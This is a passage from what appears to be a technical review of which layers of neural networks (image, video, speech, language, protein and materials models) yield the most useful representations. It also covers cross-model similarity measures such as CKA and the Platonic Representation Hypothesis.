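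Evidence on environmental sound is scarce, so this section mostly covers speech, followed by music. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (2026) includes three models trained on general audio, but tests how well their activations match human judgements of whether two voices sound alike. The match was closest in the middle layers of a classifier of everyday sounds, improved steadily with depth in a sound generator and barely changed across layers in a general-purpose model. The classifier's later layers may discard differences between voices because its labels cover only broad categories such as speech, laughter or singing.

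## Image and video models

Image GPT, which OpenAI trained to predict pixels, has its most informative layers near the middle of the network. Most image models in practical use are instead encoders, trained so that their output is a useful summary of the image. Their most informative layer is usually late and often the last, although it comes earlier for some kinds of images and some properties.

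### Fifteen image models

The broadest evidence comes from the image half of the study by Odonnat and colleagues, which tested 15 models from four families, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Google's Vision Transformer (ViT) learned from labelled photographs. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without labels, mainly by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Apple's AIMv2 learned from pairs of images and texts. Its encoder processes the image, and a separate decoder predicts image patches and words one after another.

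The 15 models have 340 blocks in total. The researchers took readings at the same eight places in each block as in the language models, averaged each reading over the image patches, and trained a linear probe on it for each of 18 labelled datasets. Adding 15 test sets of deliberately corrupted images brought the total to nearly 90,000 probe results.

The best place to read was usually the activation inside the feed-forward network, which in its standard form computes

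f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

The matrix W₁ widens a token's vector x, typically by a factor of four. The nonlinear function σ acts on the result, and W₂ returns the vector to its original width. The activation is the wide vector σ(W₁x).

The activation's 64.8 percent share of wins includes wins at every depth. The last block's activation wins most often, but it matches the best score in only about 60 of the 270 model-dataset pairs. In the other pairs, the best activation is usually still in the second half of the network.

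The results for one model, the 307-million-parameter DINOv2, show how much is at stake. The last column gives the highest percent accuracy among all 192 places in its 24 blocks:

| Dataset | Last block, residual stream | Last block, feed-forward activation | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Dishes of food | 91.7 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| Textures | 81.6 | 80.7 | 82.8 |
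| Sketches | 73.9 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Aircraft models | 70.3 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| Quick doodles (Quickdraw) | 59.6 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| Cells under a microscope (RxRx1) | 4.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| Average of all 18 datasets | 78.0 | 79.3 | 80.4 |

For food and sketches, no other location scores higher than the last block's activation. For doodles, another location scores five points higher. The doodle test set has 34,500 drawings, so the standard error is about a quarter of a point, and picking the best of 192 noisy scores could not produce a five-point gap. Earlier layers clearly outperform the last one on doodles in the 307-million-parameter version of all four families. The last block's activation is not the best location for doodles, satellite images or cells in any of the 15 models.

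Odonnat and colleagues found larger gains on datasets where the models made more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because a model that is already 99 percent accurate cannot gain five points. The pattern is much less regular when gains are measured as the share of errors removed. In the DINOv2 results, choosing the best place in the network removes about 10 percent of the errors on CIFAR-10, 21 percent on doodles and 6 percent on cells. Something about the doodles besides their difficulty therefore seems to suit earlier layers.

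The gains are also smaller in models trained on more data. Using the best place in the network instead of the last layer removes 15.7 percent of errors in ViT, which was trained on the least data, and 7.6 percent in DINOv3, which was trained on the most. There are only four families, and they also differ in training objective, so this is at most a hint that more thoroughly trained encoders have better last layers.

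### Why the wide activation does well

The activation's greater width alone does not explain its advantage over the residual stream. The vector W₁x, just before the nonlinear step, is as wide as the activation, but in the last block of the same DINOv2 model it averages 77.7 percent, compared with 78.0 for the residual stream and 79.3 for the activation. The order is the same in the other three families.

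This control is incomplete. Every entry of W₁x is a weighted sum of the entries of x, so a linear probe can compute nothing from W₁x that it couldn't compute from x, despite the extra width. The nonlinear step creates features that no weighted sum could reproduce. This step may help because of what those features represent, or only because it adds more independent features. A fairer test would replace W₁ with a random matrix of the same size, keep the nonlinear step and measure how much of the gain remained.

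Always reading the last block's activation gives better results than reading the residual stream in 63.7 percent of the pairings, and achieves about 42 percent of the gain available from reading at the best place. With the smallest ViT, however, it lowers average accuracy from 61.8 to 55.2 percent. Reading the residual stream at its best depth achieves about 32 percent of the available gain, even when the test results are used to choose that depth. Depth matters more for the activation, where reading the best layer achieves 78 percent.

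### Conflicting results on the best depth

Earlier studies of image models disagree about which layers give the best features. According to Odonnat and colleagues, Skean and colleagues found that middle layers were best in autoregressive image models such as Apple's AIM, the predecessor of AIMv2, but that the last layers were best in ViT and DINOv2. Bolya, Huang and colleagues, who built the Perception Encoder in 2025, found the best features before the output in a contrastive model, which learns to match images with their captions.

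The autoregressive AIM models have no separate decoder, so the layers that researchers probe must also help predict the next patch. In AIMv2, a decoder does most of this prediction. The encoder's last layer is therefore an interior layer of the complete network, as in the speech model Whisper, and does not have to represent the details of individual patches again. This would explain why AIMv2 behaves much like DINOv2 despite its autoregressive training.

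Pooling may explain some of the disagreement about ViT and DINOv2. These models have a class token, an extra token whose vector summarizes the whole image. Odonnat and colleagues left it out and averaged the patch vectors, because AIMv2 has no class token and they wanted one procedure for every model. Many users of DINOv2 would instead take the class token from the last layer, and it could perform better relative to earlier layers than the patch average does.

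The studies differ in their tasks too. On ordinary photographs, Odonnat and colleagues also found little to gain from using a layer before the last, so a study limited to such photographs would have missed the gains on doodles and cells. Bolya and colleagues wanted features for more uses, including input to language models and tasks that depend on where things are in the image, such as estimating depth. Contrastive models are trained to match images to captions, which favors a summary of the whole scene, so the layers near the output can lose precise locations without making the model worse at its training objective.

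*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) takes the similarity between language models and vision transformers as a sign that useful middle layers come from the dynamics of training rather than the kind of data. The earlier vision work it cites, which includes Image GPT, AIM, the video model Toto and models that learned to colour black-and-white pictures, doesn't settle the matter. All of these models have to produce the details of an image or video, so their training objective could explain the pattern.

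They also show that when CLIP, OpenAI's contrastive model, processes photographs of cars, its activations are spread most evenly over different directions in the middle layers. Their selection method picks layers in the same region, but this match is partly built in, because the method scores layers higher for evenly spread activations.

### Photographs and written words

Comparisons between model families rarely isolate the effect of the training objective, because families also differ in size and data. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) came closer by comparing three models of about a billion parameters trained on the same data: a CLIP model, a DINO model and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image.

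The researchers gave the models pictures of written words, in various fonts and sizes, and probed every layer for surface, grammatical and semantic properties. The surface properties were the presence of particular letters and the length of the word. The grammatical property was whether the word was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The semantic properties were the word's category, such as animals, furniture or tools, and whether it was abstract or concrete.

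Because guessing is easier with fewer classes, they rescaled every accuracy:

score = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

With four classes, chance is 25 percent, so an accuracy of 70 percent becomes a score of 0.6. A probe could also judge a word's length from its printed width without recognising any letters, so the researchers replaced the words with blank rectangles of the same width and subtracted the probes' score on those.

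In CLIP, surface properties were readable early, word class was most readable at intermediate depth, and meaning became clear only at a relative depth of about 0.9. DINO and MAE had strong surface information, much less grammatical information, and almost no information about meaning at any depth.

A transfer test gave a similar result. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs of objects and tested it on the written names of those objects, then did the reverse. The classifier can succeed only if a layer represents a photograph of a horse and the word "horse" similarly. In CLIP, transfer performance began to rise noticeably only after a depth of 0.9, although recognition of photographs had been rising steeply since 0.4 and recognition of written words since 0.6. In DINO and MAE, both kinds of recognition were good by a depth of 0.6 to 0.7, but transfer stayed near chance at every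 depth.

CLIP might have learned only that certain letter shapes often accompany certain objects. To check, the researchers compared each photograph with its correct label and with a word that differed by one letter, such as "horse" and "house". In the early and middle layers of all three models, the two words were about equally similar to the photograph. The correct word was more similar than the other only in CLIP's deepest layers.

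These results fit poorly with the idea that abstraction happens in the middle of a network. The meaning of a word, the most abstract property in the experiment, is clearest near the end of CLIP, but a study that probed only for word class would have reported a peak at intermediate depth. However, the figure of 0.9 applies to the meaning of written words, and CLIP recognises objects in photographs much earlier.

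The late rise also doesn't require captions. A DINO model with 7 billion parameters showed it both for meaning and for transfer between photographs and words. Its training set had 8 billion images, compared with 2 billion for the smaller versions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data. Among models trained on the same images, increasing the size from 300 million to 2 billion parameters mainly improved the surface properties.

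In DINO models with 300 million and 2 billion parameters, recognition of written words peaked in intermediate layers and then declined. The decline largely disappeared in 2-billion-parameter models trained with the same objective on images containing more text. For this property, the peak before the last layer therefore depended on the training data and was not fixed by the architecture or objective.

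### Video models

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues looked for the best layer in seven models that process video. V-JEPA 2 learned to predict the representations of missing parts of a video. The two sizes of PE-AV learned to match video, sound and text, and X-CLIP learned to match video and text. Google's Gemma 4 is an autoregressive model that generates text. Qwen3-VL-Embedding and LCO-Embedding are also built on autoregressive models, but their developers trained them further to produce embeddings.

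The researchers averaged the activations in each layer and tested them on three sets of videos: people making breakfast (Breakfast), 101 kinds of human action (UCF101) and 51 kinds of human movement (HMDB51). Linear probes had eight labelled videos per class. A separate test checked whether UCF101 videos grouped themselves by action without labels. The table gives the best layer for each test, and the largest gain over the last layer on a 100-point scale:

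| Model | Video layers | Breakfast | UCF101, probe | UCF101, grouping | HMDB51 | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 24 | 22 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 2.2 |
| PE-AV Small | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.9 |
| PE-AV Large | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| X-CLIP | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 42 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 14 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| LCO | 36 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 33 | 1.1 |

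In six of the seven models, all except Qwen3-VL, an earlier layer beats the last one on at least one test. That count overstates the case for middle layers. The last layer is best in 9 of the 28 combinations, compared with about three expected by chance. V-JEPA 2, X-CLIP and LCO have their best layers at or near the end, with gains of about two points or less. PE-AV has only four video layers, too few to say much about relative depth.

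Gemma 4 is the only clear case where the best layer comes well before the end, at a relative depth of 0.31 to 0.36, and the gains from using that layer are large. Differences in training could explain why Qwen3-VL and LCO don't show the same pattern. All three models are autoregressive, but Gemma's late layers are trained to predict the next word, while those of the other two are trained to produce an embedding. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues caution that the models also differ in data, size and architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

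How features are taken from the end of a network can matter more than which layer they come from. Gemma's default output, taken after its final processing steps, gives only 19 percent accuracy on UCF101, while a plain average of its last layer gives 71 percent and the best earlier layer gives 80 percent. In X-CLIP and LCO, by contrast, the default output is better than every layer on both UCF101 tests and on Breakfast. Overall, the best layer beats the default output in 11 of the 21 comparisons on those two datasets. The paper's text gives this number as 100, which must be a mistake.

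### Choosing a video layer without labels

The same experiment tested whether the geometry of the activations could identify the best layer in advance. For each rule, the researchers measured the regret, which is the best layer's score minus the score of the layer that the rule picks. These are the results over the 21 comparisons, on a 100-point scale:

| Rule | Mean regret | Median regret | Largest regret |
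|---|---|---|---|
| Highest RankMe | 1.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Always the last layer | 2.5 | 0.9 | 16.9 |
| Highest effective rank | 4.0 | 1.5 | 21.7 |
| Lowest local dimension | 4.5 | 0.6 | 23.8 |
| Highest local dimension | 10.0 | 3.7 | 47.3 |

Local dimension is intrinsic dimension estimated from each video's 100 nearest neighbours. RankMe measures roughly how many directions the activations for the whole dataset use. It is exp(S), where S is the entropy formula that Skean and colleagues applied to language models, except that the shares come from singular values, which measure how strongly the activations extend in each direction. Two directions with equal shares give a value of 2, and a 90/10 split gives 1.4. Effective rank is a similar measure that the researchers computed after centring the activations and giving every entry the same variance.

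RankMe has the lowest mean regret, but its median regret is barely better than the last layer's. At least half of its advantage in the mean comes from one comparison, the grouping of UCF101 videos in Gemma 4, where the last layer does unusually badly. RankMe beats the last layer in eight comparisons, ties in nine and loses in four. It could be a quick way to detect a very poor last layer, but it can't replace testing the layers on labelled data.

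Local dimension fails for a more basic reason, which is that its correlation with performance changes sign between tasks. In LCO, the rank correlation between a layer's local dimension and its performance is 0.94 on Breakfast, but on UCF101 it is −0.37 for the linear probe and −0.66 for grouping. Always choosing a layer at a peak in dimension, or always choosing one at a valley, therefore cannot work for all three evaluations.

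A geometric rule for choosing layers did even worse at finding videos from written descriptions. The researchers tried every pairing of a text layer with a video layer in the five models that place text and video in a shared space. In the best pairs, both layers were always at a relative depth of at least 0.86. Pairs whose clouds of text and video vectors lay closer together usually retrieved better. But the pair with the smallest distance between the clouds scored 0.30 below the best pair on average, on a ranking score from 0 to 1, while the models' default outputs scored only 0.01 below it.

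The distance fails because it ignores which caption belongs to which video. Suppose two captions lie at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and their two videos lie at the same positions. Retrieval is perfect if each caption shares a position with its own video and always wrong if the captions are swapped, but the distance between the clouds is zero either way.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier will sometimes receive images that belong to none of its classes, and a good detector should flag them. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested which layer is best for detecting such images in several types of image model, including CLIP, DINOv2, MAE, the Perception Encoder and ViT. They treated the thousand classes of ImageNet as familiar, and photographs of other plants and animals, scenes and textures as unfamiliar.

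For CLIP, the detector compares the image's vector with the vector of a caption for each familiar class. If sⱼ is the similarity to class j, the score is

score = maxⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

where τ sets how sharply the score responds to differences. With two classes, similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 and τ = 0.05, the score is 0.88. If the similarities are 0.21 and 0.20, so that neither class stands out, it is 0.55. The detector flags images whose score falls below a threshold.

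Most of the models detected unfamiliar images best at their final layer. Using a single intermediate layer instead gave small and inconsistent gains at most. Detection improved steadily with depth even in the Perception Encoder, although its developers had found its best features before the output.

However, the method favours the last layer. The researchers passed every layer's activations through the model's own final projection or classifier, which its developers had fitted to the last layer, and trained no new probes. An earlier layer could contain a good signal in a form that this projection or classifier cannot use. The result shows where the existing projection or classifier works best, and probes trained separately on each layer might rank the layers differently.

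Combining layers helped more than replacing the last one. Meza De la Jara and colleagues averaged the scores of the final layer and a few earlier ones. They chose the combination whose scores on familiar images were most concentrated, using no unfamiliar images. They then set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95 percent of familiar images, and measured the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted. This share fell from 42.3 to 30.7 percent in one CLIP model and from 45.6 to 29.0 percent in another, but barely changed in a larger CLIP model, from 37.2 to 37.1 percent.

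The gains were uneven even where the average improved. In the CLIP model whose average error fell from 42.3 to 30.7 percent, the error on textures fell from 57.3 to 25.5 percent, but the error on one set of scenes rose from 37.4 to 45.6 percent. Fusion was also less reliable in DINOv2 and newer contrastive models than in the smaller CLIP models. A developer who wants to use earlier layers this way would need to test them on the particular model and the kinds of unfamiliar images it is likely to receive.

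## At which depth different networks resemble each other

Most of the experiments so far examined one network at a time, but testing whether separately trained networks are most alike in their middle layers requires comparing pairs of networks. Most of the relevant literature is instead about whether networks become more alike as they improve, and many of these studies report how alike two networks are without reporting the depth.

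Early studies found that networks resemble each other most near the input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one image classifier to the remaining layers of another, with a small trained connection in between. If the combined network still works well, the two classifiers have compatible activations at the join. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that networks trained on different image datasets had similar early layers but different later ones. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites a comparable result for language models with different architectures. Early layers are probably similar because they compute things that almost every task needs,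 such as the edges in a photograph.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues also introduced the similarity score that much of the later debate is about, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each number in the vector, and let Y be the same for a layer of another network. After subtracting each column's average,

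CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent description is easier to picture. Within each layer, multiply the vectors of every two inputs together (their dot product) to get a table of how similar the inputs are. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two layers' tables. It is 1 when the tables are proportional, and the layers can have different widths.

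Suppose one layer, X, represents three inputs as −1, 0 and 1, and another, Y, represents them as −1, 1 and 0. Then YᵀX is 1, XᵀX and YᵀY are both 2, and CKA is 1/4. When each layer has only one number per input, CKA is the squared correlation, which here is 0.5².

Rotating a cloud of activations or scaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction changes the score. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property because they proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. The drawback is that a few directions with large variation can dominate the score. CKA uses the similarities between all inputs, while neighbourhood overlap uses only each input's nearest neighbours.

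### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In their analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the same underlying world. They argue, among other things, that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ.

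"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models, using neighbourhood overlap on photographs of places. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled one another more than models that did badly. The paper then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The overlap measured whether pictures that were neighbours had captions that were neighbours. Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with vision models. Those with more overlap with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

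The overlaps were small. For DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter language model OpenLLaMA, the score was 0.135 with ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs. On average, a picture and its caption shared between one and two of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues reported only the highest score over all combinations of layers for each pair of models, so their results show a trend in resemblance but not the depth at which models resemble each other.

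### Why raw scores mislead

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is width. If two layers contain only independent random noise, with d numbers per vector and n inputs, their CKA is not zero but roughly

d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, pure noise gets a similarity score of about 0.5 when the vectors have 1,024 numbers and 0.8 when they have 4,096. The chance level of neighbourhood overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, which does not depend on the length of the vectors.

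Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the relevant d is the effective number of directions, which is smaller than the width. This number can change from layer to layer even when the width stays the same, so a raw CKA curve could peak in the middle of a network just because the activations spread over more directions there.

The other cause is the search for the best pair of layers. A 24-layer network and a 36-layer network have 864 possible pairs, and the highest of 864 noisy scores will be well above the average. Deeper models have more pairs and therefore more chances of a high score. The location of the maximum is also less certain than the exact layer numbers suggest.

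Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the pictures, which destroys any real relationship, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search over layers. After many shuffles they find the threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5 percent of the time, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Scores below the threshold τ become 0. A raw CKA score of 0.60 would shrink to 0.20 if the threshold were 0.50, while a raw neighbourhood overlap score of 0.135 would shrink only to 0.117 if the threshold were 0.02.

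Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbourhood overlap stayed near 0.85. The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which is based on these results, is that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs or the distances between them.

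*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbourhood overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each layer, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links two layers share. On the same 204 pairs, this score rose with capability much as neighbourhood overlap did, and the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.968.

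The high correlation arises partly because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Each link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours, which makes the measure less global than it sounds.

The evidence about distances is stronger. You et al. gave shared links less weight when their lengths differed between the two models. In one version, a link whose lengths differed by 10 percent counted for about 0.39 of a full match. With this weighting, the average score fell to 39 percent of its original value for neighbours and 35 percent for trees. Vision and language models are thus much more similar in which inputs they group together than in how far apart they place them.

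### Do better models keep becoming more alike?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement between models about nearest neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle. With millions to choose from, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two no longer match even though both choices are reasonable.

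The neighbour overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the pool grew to 15 million pictures. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools. The overlap between pictures and text stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 percent of the pool. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent, so the "local" agreement that remains after calibration may be mostly agreement about broad categories.

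Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the capability trend continues, using 55 language models. They fitted a straight line to the models from the 2024 study and used it to predict the overlap of newer, stronger models with DINOv2. When they measured capability by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted worse than the newer models' average, with R² between −1.75 and −0.58. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by common-sense sentence completion (R² of 0.30) or by predicting Wikipedia text (0.49).

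*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) attributes the weak trend to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of what is in the picture. The study measured the overlap between 21 language models and DINOv3 on several sets of captions, then correlated it with the language models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 on Wikipedia and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the difference.

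The two studies contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Koepke and colleagues tested whether a line fitted to older models predicts newer ones, while the November study calculated one correlation across older and newer models together, which can be high even if the trend has flattened among the best models. The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on 21 models. The 95 percent range is roughly 0.3 to 0.85 for DOCCI and 0.0 to 0.75 for Wikipedia. The trend also depends on how capability is measured, since overlap on DOCCI correlated with accuracy on science questions (0.73) but not significantly with accuracy on mathematics problems.

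### Maps of every pair of layers

The November study is more useful for the question of depth, because it reports the overlap for every combination of layers. These are the results on the Wikipedia pictures and captions:

| Models compared | Highest overlap | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (24 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) | 0.143 | layers 21 and 30 |
| Two vision models | 0.538 | later layers |
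| Qwen3 8B and NV-Embed-v2 | about 0.5 | many early-to-middle pairs |

The best match between pictures and text is late in both networks, at relative depths of 0.88 and 0.83. Two vision models also agree most in their later layers. In every map, the best match comes before the final layer, but this is weaker than the claim that networks are most alike in their middle layers, which only the language pair fits.

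Even that result depends on the choice of models. Qwen3 8B generates text, while NV-Embed-v2 is trained to produce embeddings. Their objectives differ most at the output, which could explain why their late layers diverge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, the overlap between two text-generating models often peaks in later layers. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) also finds considerable similarity between late-stage representations of separately trained language models, with CKA scores of 0.595 to 0.881.

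Two language models being compared receive the same words, which may explain some of the agreement between their early layers. A picture and its caption share no raw input, so agreement between a vision model's representation of the picture and a language model's representation of the caption is better evidence of shared content.

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, used linear regression to predict one model's activations from another's. Predictions were best in the middle-to-late layers of both vision and language models. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not make the predictions worse, but removing the objects or the background did. Early language layers predicted late vision layers fairly well, but early vision layers did not predict any language layer well. The paper suggests that this is because language models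 move away from surface form sooner. Another, simpler reason may be that a caption names the objects in the picture, so a language model has the word "horse" from its first layer.

Matching layers by number or relative depth can miss these correspondences. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) examined four transformers and a Mamba model. In the transformers' middle layers, 98 percent or more of the variation lay along two directions, compared with 10 to 20 percent in Mamba. Even the four transformers' middle layers looked unlike one another, and the study concludes that comparing the same layer number across models is not meaningful.

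Other methods find more order in how layers correspond. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) matched all the layers of two networks at once and found that early layers tended to pair with early ones and deep layers with deep ones. This order doesn't establish where the networks are most alike, because two networks can go through similar stages in the same order, at different speeds, and be most alike at any of those stages.

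### Translations and photographs

The best evidence for resemblance in the middle layers comes from Acevedo and colleagues, who gave DeepSeek-V3 English sentences from novels and their translations into Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch or Hungarian. They measured how well the sentences and translations matched at each layer using the information imbalance, which is near 0 for a good match. In all six language pairs, the match was best in the network's central layers. When the researchers shuffled the translations, the imbalance was close to 1 at every layer, so the match depended on meaning.

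For English and Italian, CKA and neighbourhood overlap peaked at the same depth when Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of the last 20 tokens. When they instead joined those vectors end to end, giving more than 143,000 numbers per sentence, CKA also showed very high similarity in the first layers, but the other two measures did not. They suspect an artefact of the extreme number of dimensions. If so, the number of dimensions can distort the shape of a depth curve as well as its height.

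The translation experiment compared two inputs within one network. To compare different networks, Acevedo and colleagues gave the same English sentences to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B. The two models' activations predicted each other very well in the first layers, as expected from identical words. Prediction worsened slightly at a relative depth of about 0.1, then was good again until about halfway. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3's activations predicted Llama's much better than the reverse.

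A third comparison removed the advantage of identical words by giving Llama the English sentences and DeepSeek-V3 the Hungarian translations. The first layers now matched very poorly, and the central layers matched best. A central layer of Llama best matched layers at relative depths of about 0.45 to 0.8 in DeepSeek-V3. This supports the claim that separately trained networks resemble each other, since identical words cannot explain the match. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, both autoregressive transformers trained on large amounts of text.

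The result for images depends on the model. Acevedo and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of photographs, each showing two different examples of the same kind of object, and measured how well one set predicted the other at each layer, with a lower imbalance meaning better prediction. In Image GPT, the imbalance was lowest, at about 0.65, at a relative depth of 0.42 and rose to 0.85 at the last layer. In DINOv2, it fell until the last layer, where it was about 0.35. Information about objects, as measured with probes and nearest neighbours, had peaked at the same depths in the two kinds of model. Inputs with the same meaning thus have similar activations where a network represents that meaning most clearly.

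### Models of molecules and materials

In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the study of convergence to 59 models that process molecules, materials, proteins or text. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, while others use the three-dimensional positions of its atoms. The researchers took activations only from each model's last hidden layer, so their results cannot show at which depth the models are most alike.

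It finds substantial agreement at that layer. Models that use strings resembled models that use atomic positions, and sequence-based protein models resembled structure-based ones even more strongly. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium.

Shared training data could explain part of that trend. The test materials came from OMat24, a dataset that was also part of UMA's training data. Other models trained on OMat24 would likely both predict these energies well and resemble UMA. Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar materials, models with the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture.

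Resemblance between networks is not reliable evidence of abstraction. When the researchers gave the materials models large molecules unlike anything in their training data, almost all of the models performed poorly, yet their activations contained nearly identical information. The activations were similar because the models all failed to capture the same features. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that measures based on covariance can count a spurious correlation as a shared representation.

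### Convergence at which depth?

Whether networks are converging is independent of whether they are most alike in their middle layers. Researchers usually test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis by finding the highest similarity between any layer of one network and any layer of another, then checking whether it grows as models improve. This maximum can grow whether the most similar layers are early, middle or late. For example, if the most similar layers of vision and language models were always in the last fifth of each network, and grew more alike as the models improved, the hypothesis would gain support even though the claim about middle layers would be false.

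Language models of every quality could be most alike at mid-depth even if the better ones were no more alike than the worse ones. The dispute over whether similarity keeps increasing with capability therefore doesn't affect which layers match best.

An experiment on depth has to vary one network's training while keeping the other network fixed. Acevedo and colleagues came close to this with photographs and captions. They took DeepSeek-V3's activations for the captions at a relative depth of 0.6 and compared them with every layer of two vision models. Image GPT matched the captions best at a relative depth of about 0.4, with an imbalance of 0.40 from text to image. DINOv2 matched them best at its last layer, with an imbalance of 0.10.

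The vision models differ in size, training data and objective, so the objective may not be the only cause. But both comparisons used the same text, language model and language-model layer. The closer match was between the end of DINOv2 and a layer just past the middle of DeepSeek-V3, so two networks can strongly resemble each other at different relative depths.

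## Why the best depth moves

Image GPT matched captions best near the middle of the network, and DINOv2 matched them best at the end. Researchers have proposed several explanations for differences like this, which lead to different predictions.

The objective-mismatch explanation is that late layers specialize in whatever the network is trained to output. If so, probes for the training target should improve up to the last layer, probes for other properties should often peak earlier, and changing the training target should move the peak.

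In the tunnel effect, the activations already separate the training classes partway through the network, and the remaining layers only compress them, losing details that other tasks need. Probes for the training task should then level off early, and training on more classes should move the best layer deeper.

A theory from October 2026 starts from the structure of the data. If sentences have a hidden hierarchy, from meaning down to single words, a network that predicts the next word has to infer the upper levels and then work back down to a word. The most abstract content should therefore be clearest in the middle of the network, however many layers it has.

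### Changing the training target

Joeres and colleagues tested objective mismatch most directly by probing protein models for the task they were trained on. They hid 15 percent of the residues in 10,000 proteins and fitted a linear probe at each layer of the ESM-2 models to recover them. For the autoregressive ProGen2 models, they cut each protein at a random position and had the probe predict the next residue. In both families, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth.

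They then fine-tuned ESM-2 150M on six prediction tasks and probed it again. Accuracy on these tasks peaked before the last layer in the original model, but generally rose through the last layer in the fine-tuned copies. Probes for hidden residues did worse than before fine-tuning.

Odonnat and colleagues ran a similar test on a 12-layer Vision Transformer, using photographs of flowers, the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and two corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, one with altered contrast and one with added speckle noise. Before fine-tuning, the last layer did well on the clean photographs, but on the corrupted ones accuracy rose and then fell with depth. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose towards the final layers on all four datasets.

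The fine-tuning results show that training can move the best depth, but not why it was in the middle before. Fine-tuning attaches a classifier to the last layer and trains the whole network to make that classifier succeed, so the last layer should end up best whatever made a middle layer best originally. The probes for hidden residues are better evidence of the cause, because they show that ESM-2's late layers keep improving at the original task while they get worse at others.

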